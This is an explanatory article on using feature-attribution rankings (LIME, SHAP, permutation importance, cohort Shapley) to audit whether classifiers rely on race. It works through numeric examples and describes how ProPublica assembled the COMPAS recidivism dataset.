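# Feature-attribution rankings as a test of whether a classifier relies on protected attributes, with the COMPAS recidivism data as the main example

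## What does the ranking check test, and what does it mean for a model to rely on race?

Auditors who suspect a predictive model of discrimination often start with the ranking check. They compute how much each input contributed to the model's predictions, sort the inputs by that amount, and see how high race, sex or age ranks.

*Detection and Evaluation of bias-inducing Features in Machine learning* (2023) contains a ranking of the features in a model, fitted to records from Florida, that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. Age came first, the degree of the criminal charge second, and race fifth. An auditor who saw race that far down might conclude that it matters little to the model.

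The records are the COMPAS data, which the news organisation ProPublica published in 2016 after investigating the COMPAS tool, a proprietary risk score that US courts use. A COMPAS-trained model is a classifier that researchers fit to those records, and it is separate from the tool. *Variable importance without impossible data* (2022) notes that the tool does not take race as an input.

A classifier is a rule that assigns each case to a class, such as "will be rearrested" or "will not". *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) uses the example of a parole board to explain how a classifier is made. An actuary collects the ages, schooling and arrest histories of earlier parolees, which are the input features, and records whether courts convicted each parolee again within five years, which is the label. A learning algorithm then searches for patterns that connect the features with the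 label. The label is an imperfect measure of reoffending, since some people reoffend without getting caught and courts convict some who did not reoffend. Protected attributes, such as race and sex, are personal characteristics on which the law or an ethical rule limits differential treatment. A proxy is an input that is not protected but is statistically associated with a protected attribute, as zip code is with race in much of the United States.

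A ranking orders a model's inputs by their feature attributions, which can be local or global. A local attribution applies to one prediction. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) reproduces a chart of local attributions for a "Mr. Z", whom a model predicted to be arrested. The chart has one bar per input, and the paper concludes from the bars that the model discriminated by race in his case. A global attribution covers the model's predictions overall. In *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, Anderson and Visweswaran (2025) compute global attributions by averaging the absolute size of each input's SHAP values, which are local attributions based on game theory. Otherwise, an input that raises the predicted risk for some people and lowers it for others could average out to zero.

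Some researchers judge a model's fairness directly from the ranking. In *LimeOut* (2020), Bhargava, Couceiro and Napoli judge a model unfairly biased if its most important features include sensitive ones, and unbiased otherwise. Researchers still read rankings this way. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026) covers models that predict which patients on medication for opioid addiction will stop treatment early. Race had relatively high SHAP values, and the developers inferred that the model "relies heavily on this attribute". In *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (2023), Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues reviewed 175 articles that connect explanations with fairness and found that many were vague about which kind of fairness they meant. The word "relies" makes much of that vagueness hard to notice.

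### Direct reliance, proxy reliance and group disparity

Write A for race, X for the other inputs, f for the model, Ŷ for its prediction and Y for what actually happened.

A model relies directly on race if its output can change when race changes and every other input stays fixed: f(x, a) ≠ f(x, a′) for some x, a and a′. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) calls an input with this property influential. Suppose a court sees 100 Black and 100 white defendants, half of each group under 25, and police later rearrest half the people in every combination of age and race. A classifier flags young white defendants and older Black defendants as high risk. Changing any defendant's race but not their age reverses the prediction. Age carries no information about race here, so the model has no proxy to use. It flags 50 people in each group, with identical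 error rates.

The definition doesn't specify which output to compare. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) describes two loan applicants who differ only in group membership and who both get the loan, although the model penalises debt more heavily for one and rewards income more generously for the other. Comparing the attributions would reveal this difference, which comparing the decisions would miss.

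Proxy reliance means that the model uses other inputs in a way that carries information about race. Formally, this requires both that some quantity P computed from X is statistically dependent on A and that changing P while holding the rest fixed changes the output. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) distinguishes a variable's capacity to act as a proxy from its use as one, and notes that many sets of inputs have this capacity without the model using it. Datta and colleagues give the example of a bank that could infer race from applicants' zip codes but selects applicants by a mixture of zip codes that is unrelated to race. The definition therefore concerns a quantity computed from the inputs rather than the inputs themselves.

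An example adapted from the same paper shows proxy reliance on its own. A bank has no record of race. In mostly white zip codes it offers loans to applicants with a high interest in borrowing, and in mostly Black zip codes only to applicants with a low interest, who are unlikely to accept. If half the applicants of each race in every zip code have a high interest, the bank makes offers to 50% of each race. If repayment is also equally common across all these groups, the error rates match too. The bank still treats applicants differently by zip code, which is a close proxy for race. Effects can cancel out in this way without any intent to discriminate. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a model that favours a group through one feature and penalises it equally through another.

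Researchers disagree about how broadly to define a proxy for race, since nearly every interesting variable has some correlation with race. Tschantz considers a genetic test for the sickle haemoglobin allele, used to predict sickle cell anaemia. The result correlates with race and determines the prediction, but calling it a proxy for race seems odd when the allele has so much more to do with the disease. Datta and colleagues narrow the definition by requiring that the proxy and the protected attribute each predict the other. They leave people to judge whether a particular proxy use is acceptable, for instance because a business needs it.

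Group disparity is a difference between groups in predictions or in error rates, whatever its cause: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) ≠ P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b), or the same inequality among people with the same actual outcome. If nothing the model uses carries information about race, its predictions can differ by race only by chance in a sample, but its error rates can still differ systematically. Suppose the court from the earlier example, with 100 Black and 100 white defendants, half of each group under 25, uses a new classifier that flags everyone under 25. Police now rearrest 40 of the 50 young white defendants and 10 of the 50 older ones, but 25 of the 50 young Black defendants and 25 of the 50 older ones. The classifier does not use race, and age is still unrelated to race, so neither kind of reliance is present. But among people who are never rearrested, it wrongly flags 10 of 50 white defendants and 25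 of 50 Black defendants.

SHAP rankings of these three models would differ. For the classifier that flags young white and older Black defendants, race ties with age at the top. For the bank's model, the ranking includes only zip code and interest in a loan, not race, and it doesn't show what zip code stands for. For the classifier that flags everyone under 25, race scores zero, although 25 of the 35 defendants it mistakenly flags are Black. The check, in its usual forms, is therefore closest to a test of direct reliance. Deck and colleagues warn more generally that low importance of a sensitive feature is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to meet the formal criteria of group fairness.

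### Measures of group disparity

Auditors quantify disparity with a small set of measures. The table applies them to the classifier that flags everyone under 25.

| Measure | Definition | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive prediction rate | Share of the group that the classifier flags | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | Share flagged among those not rearrested | 20% | 50% |
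| False negative rate | Share not flagged among those rearrested | 20% | 50% |
| Rearrest rate among the flagged | Share rearrested among those the classifier flags | 80% | 50% |

The demographic parity difference is one group's positive prediction rate minus the other's, and the demographic parity ratio is one rate divided by the other. Here the difference is 0 and the ratio is 1, the values for perfect parity, even though both error rates differ widely between the groups. A familiar benchmark for the ratio is the "80% rule", under which there is cause for concern if a group's rate of favourable outcomes is less than four-fifths of the comparison group's. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) develops its definition of disparate impact from this rule.

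Which error matters more depends on the decision. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016) suggest in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* that false positives may matter most before a trial, where they can put a harmless person in jail, and false negatives in lending, where they deny loans to deserving borrowers.

A score is calibrated across groups if, among people with the same score, the same share reoffends in every group: P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = b) for every score s. If we treat the flag as a two-valued score, the last row of the table shows that it is not calibrated, because flagged white defendants have an 80% chance of rearrest and flagged Black defendants have a 50% chance. When groups differ in how often the outcome occurs, an imperfect classifier cannot have equal calibration, equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates at once,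 except in degenerate cases such as giving everyone the same prediction.

Sampling error affects all these figures. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) trained a recidivism model on data about more than 25,000 people on parole in Georgia and simulated audits with smaller samples. When the true demographic parity difference was 7 percentage points to the disadvantage of Black people, 25% of samples of 500 and more than 10% of samples of 1,000 showed a difference in the opposite direction.

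### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Two concepts in US discrimination law correspond roughly to these claims. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating people differently based on a protected attribute. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that is neutral on its face disproportionately harms a protected group, without a sufficient necessity to justify it.

Direct reliance is the nearest technical counterpart of disparate treatment, and group disparity is the nearest counterpart of disparate impact. However, a change in a model's output does not establish anyone's intent, and a gap in rates does not establish that the gap is unjustified. Zafar and colleagues show that a classifier can produce either disparate treatment or disparate impact without the other, using six fictitious pedestrians, three men and three women, whom police might stop on suspicion of carrying a weapon.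 One classifier uses only bulging clothes and closeness to a crime scene, and stops all three men but two of the women, so it has a disparate impact without disparate treatment. Another stops two men and two women, but it lets a man with a bulge in his clothes walk on and stops a woman whose other recorded inputs are identical, which is disparate treatment without disparate impact.

It is less settled whether proxy reliance counts as direct or indirect discrimination. Datta and colleagues treat it as a form of indirect discrimination, where evidence of a proxy helps explain what caused a gap in outcomes. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* argues that the difference between having the capacity for a proxy and using it can also distinguish indirect from direct discrimination.

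### Who runs the check, and with what access

Developers run the check on their own models and sometimes hire outside firms to do it. Academic researchers, journalists, campaign groups and regulators also audit models, usually with less access. Attribution software feeds altered inputs to a model and records the outputs, so the ranking check normally requires at least black-box access, which is the ability to query the model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) recommends this as the minimum for any audit. White-box access adds the model's internal workings, such as its weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) also describes "outside-the-box" access, which covers documentation, training data and the developer's own test results.

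Many real audits do not meet even the minimum. Zaccour and colleagues report that when the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights investigated a fraud detection algorithm for childcare benefits in 2021, it had only confusion matrices, which count right and wrong predictions by group. Those were enough to support a claim of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government, but nobody can compute an attribution from them. Auditors of a risk assessment tool at the US immigration enforcement agency got individual records through court orders. In France, the campaign group La Quadrature du Net had neither records nor a way to query the family allowance fund's fraud model, so in 2023 it rebuilt the model and tested the copy on invented people. A ranking from such a copy describes the real model only as well as the copy matches it.

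In simulations by Zaccour and colleagues, leaving out features of low importance did little harm to estimates of group disparity, but omitting just one important feature when querying the model could mislead the auditor.

Auditors often lack data on the protected attribute. Fairness research commonly assumes that race or sex is recorded, which is true of public benchmark datasets but much less often of an organisation's own records. Earlier work cited by Zaccour and colleagues found that guessing people's groups from proxies gives unreliable estimates of disparity. If the model does not take race as an input, the ranking has no row for it and direct reliance is impossible. Proxy reliance and group disparity are still possible, but the auditor needs race labels from another source to measure either.

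## How is the ranking computed?

LIME, SHAP and permutation importance are three common methods of computing feature attributions. All three alter a model's inputs and record the outputs, but they can rank the same inputs differently because they make different alterations and measure different effects.

A simple risk score makes the steps easier to follow:

score = 0.2 + 0.3 × (three or more priors) + 0.2 × (under 25) + 0.1 × (Black)

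Each bracket equals 1 if the description fits the defendant and 0 if it doesn't. "Priors" are earlier arrests. In the population, 40% of defendants have three or more priors, 20% are under 25, and half are Black and half white. The average score is therefore 0.2 + 0.12 + 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.41. The examples below explain the score of 0.50 for one Black defendant who is under 25 and has fewer than three priors. The score relies directly on race, since changing any defendant's race changes it by 0.1.

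### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". LIME relies on the idea that a complicated model may behave almost like a simple linear formula near a single case. It finds that formula in five steps.

1. Describe the case as a row of ones, where a 1 means that an input keeps its actual value.
2. Make many altered copies by switching randomly chosen ones to zeros, and translate each copy back into a full set of inputs.
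3. Run the model on every copy and record the outputs.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original case.
5. Fit a linear formula to the weighted results, using at most K inputs.

The fitted coefficients are the attributions. If x is the original case, z an altered copy, z′ its row of ones and zeros, and g the linear formula, LIME looks for the g that minimises

Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z′)]², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

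D is a measure of distance, and σ sets how quickly the weights fall as copies become less similar to the original.

Switching off an input for the defendant in the example means giving them three or more priors, making them 25 or older, or making them white. The score is already linear, so the fit is exact whatever the weights. The coefficients are −0.3 for having fewer than three priors, +0.2 for being under 25 and +0.1 for being Black, so race ranks last by absolute value.

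The limit of K inputs keeps the explanation short enough to read. LIME chooses the inputs with the Lasso, a form of regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then refits the formula using only the remaining inputs. If the auditor set K to 2 here, race would probably disappear from the explanation, even though it adds 0.1 to the score. An input missing from a LIME explanation may therefore still affect the prediction.

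Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier was right 94% of the time on data held back from training. LIME showed that it used words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. That pattern was an accident of the dataset, which the accuracy figure did not reveal.

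If the model curves sharply even near the case, no short linear formula will describe it well. An auditor can check for this by measuring the formula's fit on the altered copies. Ribeiro and colleagues also warn that inputs that matter near one case may not matter across the model as a whole, and vice versa.

### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that LIME and five other methods all explain a prediction as a starting value plus one number per input. They asked which numbers would satisfy three conditions:

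- The starting value and the attributions add up to the prediction.
- An input that is missing from the case gets zero.
- If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its attribution does not fall.

Only one solution meets all three, and it comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's winnings among its players according to what each one adds. In SHAP the players are the inputs and the winnings are the prediction. The attribution of input i is

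φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where n is the number of inputs and the sum covers every subset S of the other inputs. The quantity v(S) is the model's expected output when only the inputs in S are known. The second bracket is therefore the change in the expected output when input i becomes known too. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. A SHAP value is thus the average change that an input brings when the inputs become known one at a time, in every possible order.

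With no inputs known, the expected output is the average prediction. With all of them known, it is the actual prediction. The changes along the way must add up to the difference:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = f(x) − average prediction.

To compute v(S), the software fills in the unknown inputs with values from a reference distribution, here the whole population. If the score is linear and the unknown inputs are filled in without regard to the known ones, the formula reduces to the coefficient times the difference between the defendant's value and the average.

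| Input | Coefficient | Defendant's value | Average value | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three or more priors | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.12 |
| Under 25 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | +0.16 |
| Black | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.05 |

The SHAP values sum to 0.09, which is the score of 0.50 minus the average of 0.41. Race again ranks last. But if the court treats anyone above 0.45 as high risk, race decides whether this defendant is classed as high risk, because a white defendant with the same age and record scores 0.40.

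For a defendant under 25 with fewer than three priors, LIME ranks priors first because switching them would change the score most. SHAP ranks age first because it measures distance from the average, and this defendant's age is further from the average than their record. Only 20% of defendants are under 25, while 60% have fewer than three priors.

The ranking also depends on which output the auditor explains. The high-risk flag goes to everyone with three or more priors and to everyone who is both Black and under 25. The table applies the formula for race to the flag instead of the score, assuming that the three characteristics are independent in the population.

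| Inputs already known | Expected flag before race is known | Expected flag after | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.06 | 1/3 |
| Priors | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1/6 |
| Age | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1/6 |
| Priors and age | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1/3 |

The weighted average of the changes for race is 0.25. The same calculation gives 0.49 for age and −0.21 for priors, so race moves up to second place, even though the defendant and the rule are the same as before.

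An exact calculation needs v(S) for every subset. Anderson and Visweswaran's COMPAS-trained models have nine inputs, which give 512 subsets, but their models of bleeding risk have 210 inputs, which give more than 10⁶³, so in practice the software approximates. Kernel SHAP works with any model. Like LIME, it fits a weighted linear formula, but it uses weights that lead to Shapley values. TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees, and Deep SHAP uses the structure of neural networks. Anderson and Visweswaran used all three, depending on the model.

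### Permutation importance

Permutation importance skips individual cases and produces a global attribution directly. The auditor measures the model's error on a dataset, shuffles one column so that each person receives someone else's value, and measures the error again. The importance of the column is the rise in error. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, trace the method to Leo Breiman's 2001 work on random forests, which are models that combine many decision trees. In symbols,

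VIⱼ = Σ [ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ with column j shuffled)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) ],

where L is the loss, a measure of how wrong a prediction is, and the sum covers every person i.

If the classifier from the previous section, which flags everyone under 25, is wrong about 70 of a court's 200 defendants, its error rate is 35%. When the auditor shuffles age, the flags no longer have any connection with rearrest, and the expected error rate rises to 50%. Shuffling race changes nothing. Age therefore has an importance of 15 percentage points, and race has an importance of zero.

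In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) define model reliance as the error after the values are switched divided by the original error. A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and 2 means that the error doubles. For age in this example, the ratio is 0.50 / 0.35, or about 1.4. The result of a single shuffle depends partly on chance, so they average over all possible pairs of people instead.

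Some auditors instead delete the column, train a new model and compare the two error rates. Fisher and colleagues point out that this comparison involves two models and doesn't measure how much either one relies on the column. If the auditors delete race, the new model may use proxies for it. The error would then barely change, even if the original model relied heavily on race.

Unlike LIME and SHAP, permutation importance requires the actual outcomes. It reflects a change in predictions only if the change affects accuracy, so it can completely hide direct reliance on an attribute. The previous section described a classifier that flags young white and older Black defendants in a court where police rearrest half of every group. Changing a defendant's race always reverses the prediction, but the classifier is wrong half the time both before and after race is shuffled, so race gets an importance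 of zero. An auditor can avoid this problem by measuring how much the predictions change instead of how much the error rises.

### From attributions to ranks

LIME and SHAP produce a separate list of input scores for each person. The convention is to order the inputs in each list by the absolute value of their scores, as Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) describe in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*. The sign shows only whether the input pushed the prediction up or down. To rank the inputs for the whole model, the auditor has to combine the lists.

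The most common summary is the mean absolute SHAP value. Another is how often race ranks first or in the top three. The risk score has only three inputs, so the table counts how often race is in the top two. The table's SHAP values are for the score rather than the flag, and they assume that age and priors are independent. The last column gives permutation importance measured by squared error, assuming the developers fitted the score by least squares. Under that assumption, permuting an input raises the expected squared error per person by twice the input's squared coefficient times its variance.

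| Input | Mean absolute SHAP value | Share of cases in first place | Share in top two | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three or more priors | 0.144 | 88% | 100% | 0.043 |
| Under 25 | 0.064 | 12% | 20% | 0.013 |
| Black | 0.050 | 0% | 80% | 0.005 |

Race ranks last by mean absolute attribution, and it ranks first for no defendant. But it ranks second for every defendant aged 25 or older, who make up 80% of the population. Age ranks last for these defendants because being 25 or older is so common that it moves the score only 0.04 from the average. The few younger defendants have age attributions large enough to raise age above race in the mean.

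None of these summaries takes the cut-off into account. With a cut-off of 0.45, race never changes the decision for defendants aged 25 or older, although it ranks second for them. It changes the decision for every defendant under 25 with fewer than three priors, even though it ranks last for them.

Group size also affects the mean. If only 10% of the population were Black, a Black defendant's SHAP value for race would rise to +0.09 and a white defendant's would shrink to −0.01. The mean absolute value would fall from 0.050 to 0.018, though the score would still add exactly 0.1 for being Black. An auditor who looked only at the overall mean would see race appear less important as the minority became smaller. Ranking the inputs separately within each group exposes this. Anderson and Visweswaran rank them for Black people, for non-Black people, and for everyone together.

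Race often occupies several columns. Many models can't use a category such as "Black" or "white" directly, so developers give each category its own column of ones and zeros (one-hot encoding). Suppose a version of the score adds 0.05 for a 1 in the "Black" column and subtracts 0.05 for a 1 in the "white" column. The gap between the groups is still 0.1. For a Black defendant, each column now has a SHAP value of +0.025, the first because the defendant is Black and the second because the defendant isn't white. For defendants aged 25 or older, each column ranks below age, at 0.04, although race as a whole, at 0.05, ranks above it. Hwang and colleagues therefore add up the values of all the columns that encode race. The auditor should add them with their signs, person by person, before taking absolute values. Otherwise, values with opposite signs for the same person would add up instead of canceling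 out.

Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson (2023) demonstrate the whole procedure in *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes*. They trained 14 classifiers on each of four datasets, which covered health insurance, employment, law school admission and hospital readmission. They computed Kernel SHAP values, averaged the absolute values and recorded where sex ranked. Sex came last for the two classifiers that never received it and for two others that used it during training but had no access to it when making predictions. Those other two were trained under a constraint involving sex, which influenced the resulting models, but the ranking covers only what a finished model does with its inputs.

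### Marginal and conditional SHAP

The SHAP formula doesn't specify how to fill in the unknown inputs. For example, if the auditor knows that a defendant is Black but doesn't yet know their record, the missing record could be drawn from all defendants or only from Black defendants.

Marginal SHAP, also called interventional SHAP, draws it from everyone. Conditional SHAP, also called observational SHAP, draws it from people who share the known characteristics. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, set out the two definitions side by side:

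- Marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X′) ], where X′ stands for the unknown inputs, drawn from the reference distribution regardless of x_S.
- Conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ].

The two definitions agree only if the inputs are independent. Criminal record and race are not independent in the COMPAS data or in most other data about defendants, so the choice of definition can change the ranking.

For example, a model might use only priors, outputting 1 for a defendant with many priors and 0 for anyone else. Half of the defendants are Black and half are white, and 50% of Black defendants and 30% of white defendants have many priors, so the average output is 0.4. An auditor wants to explain the output for a Black defendant with many priors, and includes race in the analysis even though the model ignores it. The output is 1, which is 0.6 above the average, and the auditor divides this difference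 between priors and race.

Under the marginal definition, learning the defendant's race changes nothing, because the missing record still comes from the whole population. Race therefore gets an attribution of 0, and priors get 0.6.

Under the conditional definition, learning that the defendant is Black raises the expected output from 0.4 to 0.5, the average output for Black defendants. If the auditor already knows that the defendant has many priors, the expected output is 1 and race adds nothing. The attribution averages over the two possible orders, so race gets 0.05, the average of 0.1 and 0. Priors add 0.6 if they come first and 0.5 if they come second, so they get 0.55.

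In the original SHAP paper, Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with conditional expectations, but then simplify the calculation by assuming that the inputs are independent, which gives the marginal version. An auditor who reports "SHAP values" without further detail may therefore have computed something different from the paper's definition. One version of TreeSHAP instead fills in missing inputs by following the branches of the decision trees, and *Variable importance without impossible data* notes that this version never gives importance to a variable the model does not use.

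### "True to the model" or "true to the data"

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP depends on the purpose, and they ran one experiment in favour of each. They call marginal SHAP true to the model because it credits only inputs that the model uses, and conditional SHAP true to the data because it spreads credit among inputs that carry the same information. Earlier critics had treated the existence of two versions as a fundamental problem for Shapley-based explanations.

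In the first experiment, researchers trained a model to predict which borrowers on the lending site LendingClub would default. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and then set the features to their average values one at a time, starting from the top. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional ranking. The conditional ranking sometimes gave credit to features that had little or no effect on the model's prediction, and changing those features did not help the applicant.

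The second experiment used data on the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues selected 40 genes at random, simulated a drug response that depended on them, and trained a model that tends to pick one gene from each group of correlated genes. Here the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40, so it better suits a biologist who wants to find the genes that affect the response, whether or not the model picked them.

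An audit for direct reliance, like the loan experiment, examines what a particular model does. It needs a method that gives an input zero importance if changing that input never changes the output. Marginal SHAP has this property, but conditional SHAP does not. Chen and colleagues also trained a model, without body mass index as an input, to predict deaths within five years among 25,535 participants in a US health survey. Conditional SHAP still gave body mass index some importance, because the index correlates with waist circumference and other inputs.

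They see this as a possible advantage for detecting bias, because conditional SHAP can reveal that a model relies on proxies for a sensitive feature the developers left out. *Variable importance without impossible data* goes further and calls it essential, in questions of fairness, that a protected attribute can be assigned importance even if the model never received it.

The worked examples show the difficulty with this argument. The risk score at the start of this section adds points for being Black, and if the inputs are independent, every Black defendant has a value of +0.05 for race under both versions of SHAP. The priors-only model ignores race entirely, but every Black defendant has the same conditional value of +0.05 for race.

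Conditional SHAP can also make direct reliance look smaller. Suppose a model applied to the same population outputs 1 for Black defendants and 0 for white defendants, and ignores priors. For a Black defendant with many priors, marginal SHAP gives race the full difference of 0.5. Conditional SHAP gives race about 0.44 and priors about 0.06, because in this population having many priors is evidence that a defendant is Black. Race's share gets smaller as the other inputs become more closely correlated with race.

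In the priors-only model, the conditional value measures something close to group disparity. The model flags 50% of Black defendants and 30% of white defendants, and the value of 0.05 is exactly a quarter of that 20-point gap. An auditor who has the race labels needed for conditional SHAP could report the gap itself, which is easier to compute and understand. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler tools, such as correlation analysis, can also identify proxies.

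*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes a compromise that splits the conditional value into one part for the input's direct effect on the model and another for its dependence on other inputs. In the priors-only model, all of the 0.05 for race would belong to the second part, since changing race has no effect on the output. Reporting the two parts separately would let readers tell the priors-only model apart from the risk score.

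Conditional values are also harder to compute, because the auditor must estimate the distribution of the unknown inputs for every combination of known ones. Chen and colleagues needed six hours on a laptop to compute them for a linear model of the gene data. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that practical versions rely on approximations such as matching similar cases, and reports that conditional explanations made analysts more confident but not more accurate.

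The marginal version is the better choice for testing direct reliance with the ranking check. Its main weakness is that it runs the model on combinations of feature values that no real person could have.

### Impossible combinations and cohort Shapley

Marginal SHAP and permutation importance both combine feature values from different people. *Variable importance without impossible data* gives the example of pairing the youngest age in a set of defendants with the largest number of prior arrests. Other combinations produce a high school graduation date earlier than the person's birth date. The training data contains no such cases, so the model's outputs for them are extrapolations, which affect the ranking.

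Hooker and Mentch measured how much this can distort a ranking by simulating data with ten inputs whose effects on the outcome were known. The first two inputs were strongly correlated (0.9), and the first five had equal effects, so a correct ranking would show a five-way tie. For random forests and neural networks, permutation importance ranked the two correlated inputs above the other three, and often above an input whose true effect was 20% larger. When the inputs were independent, the rankings were correct. For linear models, the rankings were correct in both cases, because a linear formula continues in the same way outside the range of the data.

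Shuffling one of two correlated columns creates combinations that are far from any real case. A random forest then bases its prediction on distant cases, which may differ greatly from the original one. The prediction changes a lot, so the shuffled input looks important. In an audit, this could raise or lower the rank of race even if the model still treated race the same way, because other inputs might gain or lose importance for reasons unrelated to real defendants.

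One remedy is to restrict the shuffling. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) tests three ways to keep the shuffled data closer to real cases and finds that they identify the truly important variables far better than ordinary shuffling.

Cohort Shapley, the method that *Variable importance without impossible data* advocates, uses only real people's data rather than invented cases. It still uses the Shapley formula, but defines v(S) as the average prediction for the cohort, the real people who resemble the target on the inputs in S. The cohort shrinks as inputs are added to S, and an input is important if adding it changes the cohort's average prediction considerably.

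The priors-only model illustrates this with 200 defendants, 100 Black and 100 white. The target is again a Black defendant with many priors.

| Criteria | Cohort | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | All 200 defendants | 0.4 |
| Black | 100 defendants | 0.5 |
| Many priors | 80 defendants | 1 |
| Black and many priors | 50 defendants | 1 |

From these averages the formula gives race 0.05 and priors 0.55, the same as conditional SHAP. The two methods always match if every input is a category and the auditor estimates the conditional averages directly from the data. Cohort Shapley therefore avoids impossible combinations, but like conditional SHAP, it leaves the meaning of a nonzero value for race ambiguous.

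The method needs only a list of people with their characteristics and predictions, so an auditor who can't query the model can still use it. *Variable importance without impossible data* applies it to the COMPAS tool's predictions for 5,278 Black and white defendants. Race received a positive value for every Black defendant and a negative value for every white defendant, although the tool does not take race as an input. The priors-only model would produce the same pattern.

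An auditor can also apply cohort Shapley to the model's errors instead of its predictions. The value for race then describes how much the expected error changes when we learn a person's race, which brings the method closer to measures of group disparity based on error rates.

The auditor has to decide who counts as similar. This is simple for race and sex, but for age and the number of priors the auditor has to choose ranges. The COMPAS analysis used three age groups and five groups for prior arrests. The developers of the method consider this a burden, but prefer it to leaving the decision to another opaque algorithm, because people can inspect and dispute the ranges one variable at a time.

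Cohorts also shrink as the number of inputs grows. With nine or ten detailed inputs, a defendant may be the only member of the final cohort, and many intermediate averages may depend on a handful of people. Wider ranges make the cohorts larger, but they group defendants whom the model treats differently.

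## What is the COMPAS data, and how sound is it as a fairness benchmark?

The 5,278 defendants in the cohort Shapley analysis come from records that ProPublica collected in Broward County, Florida, to check the COMPAS tool for racial bias. Researchers have fitted many classifiers to the same records. How high race ranks in the feature attributions for these classifiers depends partly on what the records include and omit, and on which column the researchers chose to predict.

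### The COMPAS tool

COMPAS is short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Northpointe, now called Equivant, developed it. Broward County uses its scores mainly to decide whether to release or detain defendants before trial. Judges elsewhere consult the scores at sentencing, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed in the 2016 Loomis case.

Most defendants answer a questionnaire when the jail books them. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, describe what happens next, as far as Northpointe's documentation reveals it. The company collects 137 variables and combines them into subscales, such as criminal involvement, substance abuse, and vocational and educational problems. A weighted sum of the subscales and two ages gives a raw score. For violent reoffending the documented formula is

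raw score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocational and educational problems + w₅ × history of noncompliance.

The software then converts the raw score into a whole number from 1 to 10 by comparing it with the scores of a local population. Northpointe labels 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". The weights are secret, and so is how the answers make up each subscale.

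Race is not an input, but some of the questions could still carry information about it, such as those asking how hard the defendant finds it to get a job above minimum wage, or whether there is much crime in their neighbourhood.

The public data contain few of these answers. Rudin and colleagues added probation records to ProPublica's files, which let them compute all four items of the criminal involvement subscale and eight of the nine items on history of violence. They had none of the 12 vocational and educational items and none of the 10 on substance abuse. A model trained on the public data therefore uses a much narrower range of information about each defendant than COMPAS does.

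### How ProPublica built the dataset

According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the reporters used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people whom the Broward County Sheriff's Office had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial. They then downloaded about 80,000 criminal records, up to April 1, 2016, from the county clerk's website and added jail and prison records.

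These sources shared no identification number, so the reporters matched people by first name, last name and date of birth. Typing errors led to some wrong matches. In a random sample of 400 cases, ProPublica found an error rate of 3.75%, give or take 1.8 percentage points.

The reporters defined recidivism as a new arrest within two years for an offence that led to a jail booking and took place after the one that prompted the assessment. They left out traffic tickets, some violations of municipal ordinances and arrests for missing a court hearing.

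Two versions of the data matter most for later research. The larger one covers 7,214 people for whom ProPublica believed it had two years of information. According to the case study *Predicting Crime*, it has 53 columns, including age, sex, race and the tool's scores. The smaller one covers 6,172 people, because it also requires that the reporters could link the assessment to a criminal case with an arrest or charge within 30 days of the assessment. Of these people, 3,175 are Black and 2,103 are white. Many researchers keep only those two groups, a total of 5,278 people, and drop the other 894, about one in seven, whom the sheriff's office recorded as Hispanic, Asian, Native American or "Other".

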